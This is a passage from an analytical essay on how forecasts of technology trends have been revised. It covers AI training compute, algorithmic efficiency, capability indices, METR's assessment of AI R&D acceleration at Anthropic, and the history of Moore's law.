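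The wrong growth rate explains less than half of this miss. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero at 4.2 times a year, the rate Epoch later measured for frontier models after 2018, a forecaster in 2017 would still have expected 6.5 × 10^24 operations by GPT-3's release, 22 times the actual figure. The faster rate multiplies that error by a further 14. Most of the error came from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which had used far more compute than other large models of its day, mainly to simulate games that it could learn from. In the data that Sevilla and colleagues used, no model overtook it until August 2021.

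### Why the trend didn't hold

OpenAI's estimate seems to have been accurate for the period it covered. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to 31 models from almost the same years, twice as many as OpenAI used, and got a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. For the 62 models from December 2017 to February 2022, they got 4.5 months. But a single trend line through all 93 models gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than in either period.

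This odd result arises because the earlier line ends at about 10^21 operations and the later one begins at about 5 × 10^19, a twentyfold drop. Joining the two periods without the drop would give a doubling time of about 4.1 months. Most of the revision from 3.7 to 5.7 months therefore reflects a change in the typical size of the models in the data rather than slower growth within either period.

Sevilla and colleagues suggested that either a single trend slowed after 2017 or a separate group of unusually well-funded, very large models split off in late 2015. They preferred the second explanation, in which the computing power used to train ordinary models kept doubling about every four months, while the doubling time for the very large models rose from 3.0 to 8.7 months. The 3.0-month figure is based on only seven models.

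OpenAI's selection rule made it likely that its chart would end with such models. An appendix lists important results that needed little compute and were left out of the trend. One was the original transformer, the 2017 design behind GPT-3. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero in the same year. Leaving it out was reasonable in a study of the largest runs, but record-setting runs often involve unusually high spending, and such runs at the end of a chart steepen the line. OpenAI applied its rule loosely at the start of the chart, where it included DQN, an early game-playing system that used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet. A low early point also steepens the line.

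AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master made growth look faster in 2018, when they were at the end of the data, but slower by 2024, when they were at the start of the recent period. Epoch AI found that frontier compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018 if it excluded both models, and 3.3 if it included them.

Then there was the cost. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford the trend. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, but the price of a given amount of it was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Companies would reach that limit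 in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government, spending 1% of GDP, could go on for five or six. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so the trend could last ten years at the very most. (A slip in the footnotes makes most of these periods about 8% too long, which doesn't affect the argument.)

Like Carey, Ben Garfinkel doubted the importance of OpenAI's finding largely because he expected the trend to end soon, according to the essay *On AI and Compute*. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years.

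Carey's argument was sound, but the trend ended before spending reached the ceiling. On Carey's assumptions about prices, a run on the trend line in May 2020 would have cost $1 billion to $3 billion. The largest companies could easily have afforded that, but nobody chose to spend it. Epoch tentatively suggests that the trend ended because researchers in the 2010s had been catching up with hardware that was already available, and because runs above about 10^22 operations needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. An affordability limit gives the latest date a trend could end, so forecasters who treat it as the expected date will usually predict too late an end.

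### The choice of models in 2024

Epoch's revisions show that its estimate of compute growth for large models depends heavily on which models count as "large". In 2022 Epoch counted a model if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above average, on a logarithmic scale, for its two-year period. In 2024 it switched to counting models that were among the ten largest when released. On the same data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year (doubling every 6.4 months) and the new one gives 5.3 (doubling every 5.0 months). By comparison, tripling the number of models had only moved the estimate for notable models from 4.4 to 4.1 times a year. The exact cut-off in the new rule hardly matters, since any number from the top 5 to the top 20 gives growth of between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year.

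Epoch checked its 4-to-5 range by projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and both projections were close. This is a weak test, because the data behind the range included those two models. Epoch also reported what it would have found using only models released before GPT-3, which is closer to a real forecast. In that data, training compute had been growing 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Projected from GPT-3 to December 2023, those rates give 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^26 operations. Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 lies between them, but the higher forecast is 15 times the lower, solely because the two count different models.

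### Anthropic's correction

All these trends depend on the assumption that each model's compute is known. For recent models it usually isn't, because AI companies stopped publishing the details that OpenAI relied on in 2018. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

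Outside estimators began revising at once. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic's figure covers all stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that an earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 models had been 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov now supposes that Anthropic used about half as many chips and did the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit, which roughly halves the operations a chip can do in a second. Together these assumptions cut the estimate by a factor of four, although they only halve the assumed amount of hardware. Most people, like OpenAI in 2018, count operations regardless of precision, so a switch between number formats can look like a change in compute.

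The effect on the trend depends on which other estimates are wrong. If compute was overestimated by the same factor for every model since 2020, the growth rate would stay at 5 times a year, but correcting only the recent models would lower it. For example, if models were evenly spaced over six years and their compute grew 5 times a year, cutting the estimates for all the final year's models by a factor of four would lower the fitted rate to 4.1 times a year and raise the doubling time from 5.2 months to 5.9. If only one in five of the final year's models needed the correction, the rate would fall only to 4.8.

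After the news, Nesov lowered the estimates of compute but kept the same growth between generations. The estimate for the next generation of frontier models, due in 2027, also fell by a factor of four, from 6 × 10^27 operations to 1.5 × 10^27. If compute grows fivefold a year, this means each level arrives about ten months later.

There is also reason to suspect that the fitted growth rate is somewhat too high. A rule that selects the five or ten models with the largest *estimated* compute will pick up more overestimates than underestimates, as with METR's longest tasks. This bias grows as companies disclose less, because the estimates then have larger errors. Disclosure has declined, so the bias should be worse for recent models, which would steepen the line. Correcting the estimate for a Claude model might then replace that model in the top five with another.

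The correction matters more to anyone who uses compute to judge which models are most capable. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Fivefold yearly growth from that point gives almost 4 × 10^27 by mid-2026, nearly 40 times the ceiling for most of that year's Claude models. Epoch's trend may still be right for the largest training runs. But better algorithms mean that some leading models now need much less compute, so forecasters can no longer assume that the largest runs produce the best models.

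### Total chip capacity

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train one model. Total chip capacity is the amount of arithmetic all the world's AI chips could do in a given time, including the chips that run finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), which means it doubles about every seven months. Epoch AI bases this estimate on chip companies' revenues and other financial disclosures, and measures capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

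Newly added capacity has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to an estimate Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. That is slower than the 3.3 times a year Epoch estimated for total capacity, but Epoch also fitted that figure to quarterly chip sales. Most of the difference probably arises because the 3.3 estimate covers a longer period that includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in total capacity will settle towards the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

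Training compute can grow faster than chip capacity for a while, because companies can train for longer and devote a larger share of the world's chips to one model. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Without longer runs, training compute would have grown about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, not far above the growth in chip capacity. Epoch expects training times to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would make little economic sense. It also estimates that the leading AI developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they have some room to increase their share. Once they can't increase it further, training compute could grow only about as fast as the supply of chips. If that supply kept growing at its recent rate, training compute would double every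 nine months instead of every five.

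## Progress in AI algorithms and in overall capability scores

AI models also improve because researchers find better algorithms, which let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures that saving. If a level of performance took 100 units of compute 12 months ago and takes 50 now, efficiency has doubled.

Published doubling times for algorithmic efficiency have fallen from 16 months in 2020 to less than five in 2025. Most of the fall comes from measuring different things, rather than from researchers repeatedly revising the same forecast.

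### The estimates in one unit

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) looked for the training run that used the least compute, at each later date, to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy at recognising images. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. This result depends on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the data, the reduction would have been 30-fold and the doubling time about 18 months.

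In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to data from 103 transformers and 127 models of other designs. The formula uses a model's size, amount of training data and date to predict how badly it guesses text. Efficiency doubled every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance by a capability score that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI. They first looked at families of models that share the same algorithms and data, such as Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, only compute varies, so the slope of capability against the natural logarithm of compute, k, shows what extra compute buys. Across the best models of each date, they then credited algorithms with whatever improvement compute could not explain. That remainder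 was 0.297 points a year, and k averaged 0.168, so

yearly saving = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate of k comes from three families of four models each, and small differences in it greatly change the estimated compute saving. A lower k means more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms, and it also makes each point of that improvement equivalent to more compute. The saving is fourfold a year with the k of 0.20 from LLaMA 2, and twentyfold with the k of 0.12 from LLaMA 3.1. Including statistical error, the yearly factor ranges from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50.

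*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reconstructed the history of language models from experiments and found a slower rate of algorithmic progress than the 2024 estimate.

| Estimate | Performance measured by | Period | Yearly saving | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 0.75 | 16 months |
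| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.1 | 11 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | Models to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.6 (0 to 5.6) | 4.6 months |

Only the two middle rows measure roughly the same thing over the same years, so the decrease between them is the closest to a real revision. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill's critique of the 2024 estimate. In the historical data, models with better algorithms also tended to have more compute, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Whitfill argued that correcting for this might cut the total saving about tenfold. A cut from 22,000 to 2,200 would mean a doubling about every ten months, close to the rate from the experiments.

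The step from 16 months to eight reflects a switch from images to text. The step from eight months to 4.6 reflects a different measure of performance, which also changes what counts as an algorithm. Benchmark scores benefit from training methods that teach a model to reason at length before answering, whereas the language-model estimates cover only the initial training on text. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues quote puts the gain from reasoning at ten times the initial training compute. Spread over three years, a tenfold gain adds 1.1 doublings a year, enough to account for the difference between 1.5 doublings a year (one every eight months) and 2.6 (one every 4.6 months). Extrapolating from 16 months to eight to 4.6 would therefore be a mistake, since nobody has measured a single quantity speeding up like this.

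### Savings that depend on size

The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that algorithms have a single rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, with at most 29 million adjustable parameters, and switched individual algorithmic improvements on and off. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. This was less than the 21.7 given by multiplying their separate savings, because the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for things they did not test, such as better data, the total reduction stayed below a factor of 100.

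The rest of the 22,000-fold saving most likely came from improvements that save more compute at larger scales. One was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its saving was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one, and extrapolating to 2023 training budgets of about 10^22 operations gives 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale added 2.6. Multiplied together, these three factors give about 3,360.

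Efficiency therefore grew at very different rates over the same period, depending on the amount of compute used. At 2023 compute budgets, it doubled about every 11 months. For someone limited to 10^16 operations throughout, it improved by a factor of about 20 in total, doubling roughly every 30 months.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on which old algorithm is the baseline. Many recent transformers use a "mixture of experts", which runs only part of the network on each piece of text. If a developer trains such models with more compute every year, their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, which is a growth rate of zero. Both calculations are right, and neither requires any new invention after the first year.

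This matters to anyone who forecasts compute and algorithms separately and then multiplies the results, because if chip supply slows the growth of training compute, some of the measured algorithmic progress will slow too. The size of this effect is uncertain because the 352-fold figure extrapolates a long way from very small models, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also cover algorithms only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

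A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster while the supply of chips hardly grows. Whether it could happen depends partly on how much algorithmic progress a given increase in research effort produces. Past estimates of that progress are too high for judging this if they include savings that appeared only because compute grew. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks it barely affects AI companies' own figures.

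Davidson guesses that companies compare each model with the one before. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a saving of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of size, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the saving is 2.5-fold. Measured in doublings, the corrected saving is about a quarter smaller. The correction is small because compute only tripled between the two models, whereas the LSTM comparison covers a decade of growth.

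The reply's arithmetic is sound, but all its numbers and its guess about how companies measure are made up. It also doesn't address the published estimates that compare algorithms across a decade. Davidson asks companies to publish both versions of the calculation, which would show how large the correction is.

### One score from many benchmarks

An overall capability score avoids having to divide credit between compute and algorithms. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed to deal with a practical problem. A benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail almost everything on it and later ones get almost everything right. Their solution was to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models at the same time:

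expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The researchers chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmark, as long as models in between link them through shared benchmarks.

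The scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and Epoch AI stretches the scale for its public index. A score of 160 is therefore not twice as good as 80, and the index has no doubling time, although the number of points gained per year can double. To interpret the scale, Ho and colleagues matched scores to METR's time horizons and found that each extra unit of C multiplied the horizon by about 40. The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), which corresponds to horizons that double about every four months.

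Another analysis looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the capability scores, joined at the date that best fit the data. That date was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and by 0.689 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast.

The result fell just short of the twofold threshold that the researchers had set for declaring an acceleration. In their own tests on simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. If a forecaster initially thought an acceleration was as likely as not, a detection would raise that probability only from 50% to 72%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration.

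METR's time horizons had also suggested a speed-up in 2024, which is some support, but the two series include many of the same models, so anything peculiar to those models would affect both. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for a faster trend. They arrived only in the autumn of 2024, several months after the fitted break, but there are too few leading models each year to date the break precisely.

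Epoch AI still reports faster improvement since reasoning models appeared. In *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's index, which was above the recent trend and five points above the previous record. They called it "just one data point". Epoch had just changed the index's statistical method, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so readers can be fairly confident that the new method did not produce the record.

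### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Over 11 weeks its staff interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's main conclusion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

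Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with the best models close to the maximum score.

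Adding unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a document that Anthropic published with an earlier model, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The unreleased models rule out the explanation that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, which Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from the released models alone.

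They do not rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. In the forum thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. Two of the unreleased models shared dates with public ones and probably came from the same initial training, so they add less information than two separate models would. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump happens once. If the slope is 1.9 times the old one, the next year brings as much progress as 1.9 years at the old pace. With the jump and the smaller acceleration, it brings 1.63 years' worth, about three months less.

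METR's own time horizons offer a rough check. At the pace that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024, horizons should double about every 100 days, which is close to what METR measured for that period. At twice that pace, they would double about every 50 days. But METR's November update, published two weeks after the assessment, reported a doubling time of 110 days. The update covered other companies' models and used new tasks, so it doesn't refute the assessment, but it gives no sign that the whole field was moving twice as fast.

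METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Capability depends on both compute and algorithms, so if compute grows at its old pace, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithmic progress must therefore have sped up by more than a factor of two, and estimated the speed-up at 2.5 to 3 times.

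The published growth rates give a similar answer. Fivefold yearly growth in compute is 2.3 doublings, and a sixfold saving from algorithms is 2.6, for a total of 4.9. If the total doubles to 9.8 and compute stays at 2.3, algorithms must supply the other 7.5, which is 2.9 times their old rate. But 7.5 doublings is a saving of about 180-fold a year, far above both the top of the 1-to-50 range and the tenfold gains that Davidson had heard rumoured from AI companies. Perhaps Anthropic's compute grew more slowly than the industry trend, or an index point no longer corresponds to as much compute as it once did. The true acceleration may also be nearer the bottom of METR's range.

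Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which are directly relevant to the 180-fold puzzle. METR added that much of the material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. A forecaster should therefore treat "about twice as fast" as an informed judgement, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, rather than as a measurement.

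The assessment also showed how much detail a public summary can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. A private version read by METR gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is equally true of 1.2.

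## Moore's law and its slower restatements

The AI trends are too recent to check a ten-year forecast against the outcome, but Moore's law allows several such checks. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild and later co-founded Intel, published a growth rate for computer chips in 1965 and halved it in 1975. Others have since given the law doubling times ranging from 18 months to three years, often while measuring something different.

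### Ten years ahead from five points

Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that putting more components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on a chip makes each one cheaper, until the chip becomes so complex that too many copies come out faulty. So at any time, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965 and estimated that it had been doubling every year. Ten more years of doubling would take it to about 65,000 by 1975.

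According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the trend line went through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. The first point was a single transistor, and doubling one component every year for 16 years gives 65,536. Moore also checked that the forecast was physically possible. With the manufacturing precision of the day, 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. He saw no reason for the rate to change much within ten years, though he called the longer term "a bit more uncertain".

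The most complex chip on Moore's chart for 1975 was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a type of memory that packs its components side by side. It stored 16,384 bits, and Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, counted it as 32,000 components. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two, or one doubling out of ten. By comparison, extending OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute to GPT-3 gives a figure about 300 times too high after less than three years.

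Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* calls the 1965 forecast wrong. The forecast was for chips with the lowest cost per component, and Intel stopped making the CCD after a few months, so it probably never qualified. Intel's 8080 processor, from about the same time, had only 4,500 transistors, a fourteenth of the number forecast. But processors are less densely packed than memory, and an ordinary 16-kilobit memory chip of the period also had about 32,000 components, so the factor of two doesn't depend on one unusual product. Tuomi's point about dates is harder to answer, because if a chip belongs to the year when it sold in bulk, presumably at its cheapest, the 16-kilobit memories belong to about 1983.

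### A reason for growth to slow

In 1975 Moore had a forecast that looked accurate and a chart with no sign of a slowdown. He cut the growth rate anyway. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three parts:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5.0 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 |
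| All three together | about 64,000 | 16 |

Cleverness, such as wasting less space between components, covered the growth that the first two factors could not explain. As Tuomi points out, Moore calculated its contribution as if the 1975 chip had about 64,000 components. With the actual 32,000, the factor is 50.

Moore thought that better packing could add at most another factor of four, because a charge-coupled device (CCD) had almost no wasted space left. He expected the other two sources of growth, larger chips and finer features, to continue at their old rates. Together they had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 20.6 months. Moore predicted that the industry would settle into a new pace of roughly one doubling every two years by 1980.

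Refitting the line would not have given that warning. The number of components on a chip rose from one in 1959 to 32,000 in 1975, which is 15 doublings in 16 years, or one every 12.8 months. The next table extends each approach to 1985. By about that year, Intel had developed a one-megabit memory chip, which had roughly 2.1 million components if each bit counts as two, as in the 1975 figure.

| Forecast for 1985 | Components | Compared with 2.1 million |
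|---|---|---|
| 1965 line, still doubling every year | 67 million | 32 times too high |
| Line refitted in 1975, doubling every 12.8 months | 22 million | 10 times too high |
| Moore's 1975 forecast: every year to 1980, then every two years | 5.9 million | 2.8 times too high |
| Larger chips and finer lines only, every 20.6 months | 1.9 million | 11% too low |
| Every two years from 1975 | 1.0 million | Half the outcome |

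Moore's published forecast did much better than either straight line, and it would have done better still if he had not put the slowdown off until 1980. He explained in 1995 that he had expected a few more years of yearly doubling because Intel was about to announce a CCD with four times the memory and was working on another with 16 times. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from a chip's packaging could destroy stored bits. CCDs were especially vulnerable, so the new memories never went on sale, and growth slowed immediately. Moore concluded that he should have followed his own calculation and ignored what he knew about coming products.

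The calculation held up for another decade. Memory chips held 16 kilobits in 1975, and Moore expected them to reach 64 megabits in 1995 or 1996. That is 12 doublings in 20 or 21 years, or one every 20 to 21 months.

Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, finds the 1975 forecast less impressive because Moore was an insider and could have known that Intel's engineers were running out of clever ideas. That is a fair point about Moore's foresight, but it supports his method, because knowing why the trend had grown was more useful than having another point on the chart.

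The numbers behind Moore's reason also mattered. He put a ceiling on one source of growth and had measured rates for the other two, finer lines and larger chips, which later observers could check separately. By 1995, line width was almost exactly on its earlier trend and chip area was slightly below it.

In 1995, Moore gave another reason to expect a slowdown. A machine for making chips had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, while the industry's spending was growing far faster than its revenue. He concluded that money would limit progress, as Carey later did about AI training costs. This reason was much less useful for forecasting because he gave no new rate or date.

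### One name for several quantities

Moore had already changed the law's subject by 1975, from the chip with the cheapest components in his first forecast to the most complex chip on the market in his second. The second chart shows no chips between 1965 and 1968. Mollick found the explanation in a 1979 article, in which Moore wrote that hardly any products of those years had come near the limit of what was possible. Including them would have made the growth look much less regular.

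The best-known version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, isn't Moore's. "I never said 18 months," he told an interviewer in 2000, as quoted by Tuomi. By Moore's account, a colleague at Intel had combined the two-year doubling of transistors with rising chip speeds. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* (2013) names the colleague as David House, an Intel executive, and describes the figure as a forecast of chip performance. Doubling every two years is 0.5 doublings a year and doubling every 18 months is 0.67, so chip speed had to supply the other 0.17 doublings, or growth of about 12% a year.

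People then applied the 18-month doubling time for performance to the number of transistors. Intel's website did so in 2002 and attributed the result to Moore's 1965 article. The 2001 edition of the industry's international roadmap defined the law as a doubling of components every 18 months, although its near-term forecasts for processors were based on a doubling every three years. Over a decade, the first rate gives 100-fold growth and the second tenfold.

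The 18-month version fits Tuomi's data badly. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion, roughly 35 times the actual number, while doubling every two years would have produced 52 million, only 24% too many.

Even that good fit depends on a change in what the chips contained. Tuomi found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, 33 months after the introduction of the 80386, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The total transistor count caught up because Intel began putting more memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. In 1998, Intel replaced a Celeron that had 7.5 million transistors with one that had 19 million, a couple of months after the first came out, and the extra transistors were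 memory. Measured by transistor count, that was more than two and a half years of progress at the rate of one doubling every two years.

Mollick's own estimate shows how easily the quantity being measured can change. He calculated that the number of transistors per square millimetre on memory chips doubled every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and he called this Moore's law. But his measure leaves out the growth in chip area that Moore had included, so his 26 months is further from Moore's two years than it looks.

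Transistor counts and performance later separated altogether. For decades, smaller transistors had used less power, so chipmakers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) puts the end of this pattern, known as Dennard scaling, at around 2006. Manufacturers turned to processors with several cores, which work on different tasks at once. Growth rates in *KHARMA* (2024), a work on software for astrophysical simulations, show the effect on performance up to 2023:

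| Measure of performance | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One core of an ordinary processor | 0.12 | 8.3 years |
| All cores of an ordinary processor | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | 0.49 | 2.0 years |

A forecaster who in 2006 expected performance to double every 18 months would have been far too optimistic about all three, but the size of the error depends on the program. Software that can't divide its work among many cores gained very little from the extra transistors.

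### Planning around the forecast

Chipmakers came to treat Moore's law as a schedule, which makes its later accuracy harder to interpret. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) calls it "a guiding principle for the semiconductor industry". If companies try to have each new generation ready by the date the trend implies, the trend will look accurate partly because they aimed for it.

This can't explain much of the early success. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anyone was planning a business around the 1975 forecast, and Mollick finds that the industry's pace became closely identified with the law only by the mid-1980s, so the comparison with 1985 is a reasonably fair test.

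Mollick argues that competition from Japan held the industry to a regular pace in the later period. American companies tried to include advanced techniques in their 64-kilobit memory chips and ran into delays. In earlier years, such delays would have held back the whole generation of chips. Instead, Japanese companies upgraded their existing designs, reached the market almost two years ahead of most American rivals and took control of it. After that, companies stood to lose heavily if they were late or attempted too much at once.

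The story is good evidence that competition kept chips on schedule but weaker evidence that the forecast did, since a company that fears losing its market will hurry even without a forecast. Tuomi rejects the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy and credits the industry's unusual economics, in which supply largely determined development. A forecast could more plausibly influence the outcome through shared roadmaps. Chipmakers and their equipment suppliers have to be ready for a new generation of chips at the same time, and they can use a published trend to agree on a date.

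No one can observe how the industry would have developed without Moore's forecast, so it is unknown how much the forecast influenced it. But if companies were treating the forecast as a target, a close fit to the trend is weaker evidence that the trend will last. They may be spending more and more to keep up with it, as Moore's figures for the cost of machines suggest, and the chart will show no sign of this until they fall behind.

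### From two years to three

In July 2015, Intel announced that it had missed the two-year pace of Moore's law. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the last two changes of manufacturing technology had shown a pace "closer to 2½ years than two" (Higginbotham, 2015, *Intel's tweaking Moore's Law, like Moore's Law still matters*). Over ten years, doubling every 2½ years instead of every two cuts expected growth from 32-fold to 16-fold.

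Intel compared the change with Moore's 1975 revision and called such transitions "a natural part of the history of Moore's Law". But Moore predicted a slowdown before it appeared in the data, from an analysis of where growth came from, while Krzanich reported one that had already happened, based on two transitions. According to Wikipedia, the industry's 2010 roadmap had already forecast that transistor counts would double only every three years after 2013.

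Intel slowed its estimate again in 2023, when a later chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said that the industry was "probably doubling effectively closer to every three years now", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. At that rate, growth over ten years falls to tenfold. Intel's press material from September of that year still gave the doubling time as two years.

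In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) presented results from a new database of processors, built with colleagues at MIT, and also concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The main chart compares transistor counts from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years. Yet Our World in Data lists an article whose title states that the law has accurately predicted transistor counts over the last 50 years.

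Estimates of Moore's law can disagree partly because they track different chips. Koomey plots each year's average processor, whereas Moore in 1975 plotted the most complex chip of any kind. The average can fall behind a two-year doubling while the most complex chips keep up. The period matters too, since a single trend line through all 50 years can hide a recent slowdown.

The definition of Moore's law is still changing. As the size of cells (the small standard blocks of a chip's circuitry) became more important for density, Imec, a Belgian research institute that works with the chip industry, redefined the law in its 2026 roadmap (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). A doubling time for density alone would not be comparable with Moore's, because larger chips supplied nearly half of the growth that he expected to continue after 1975.

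## Solar power forecasts that were raised year after year

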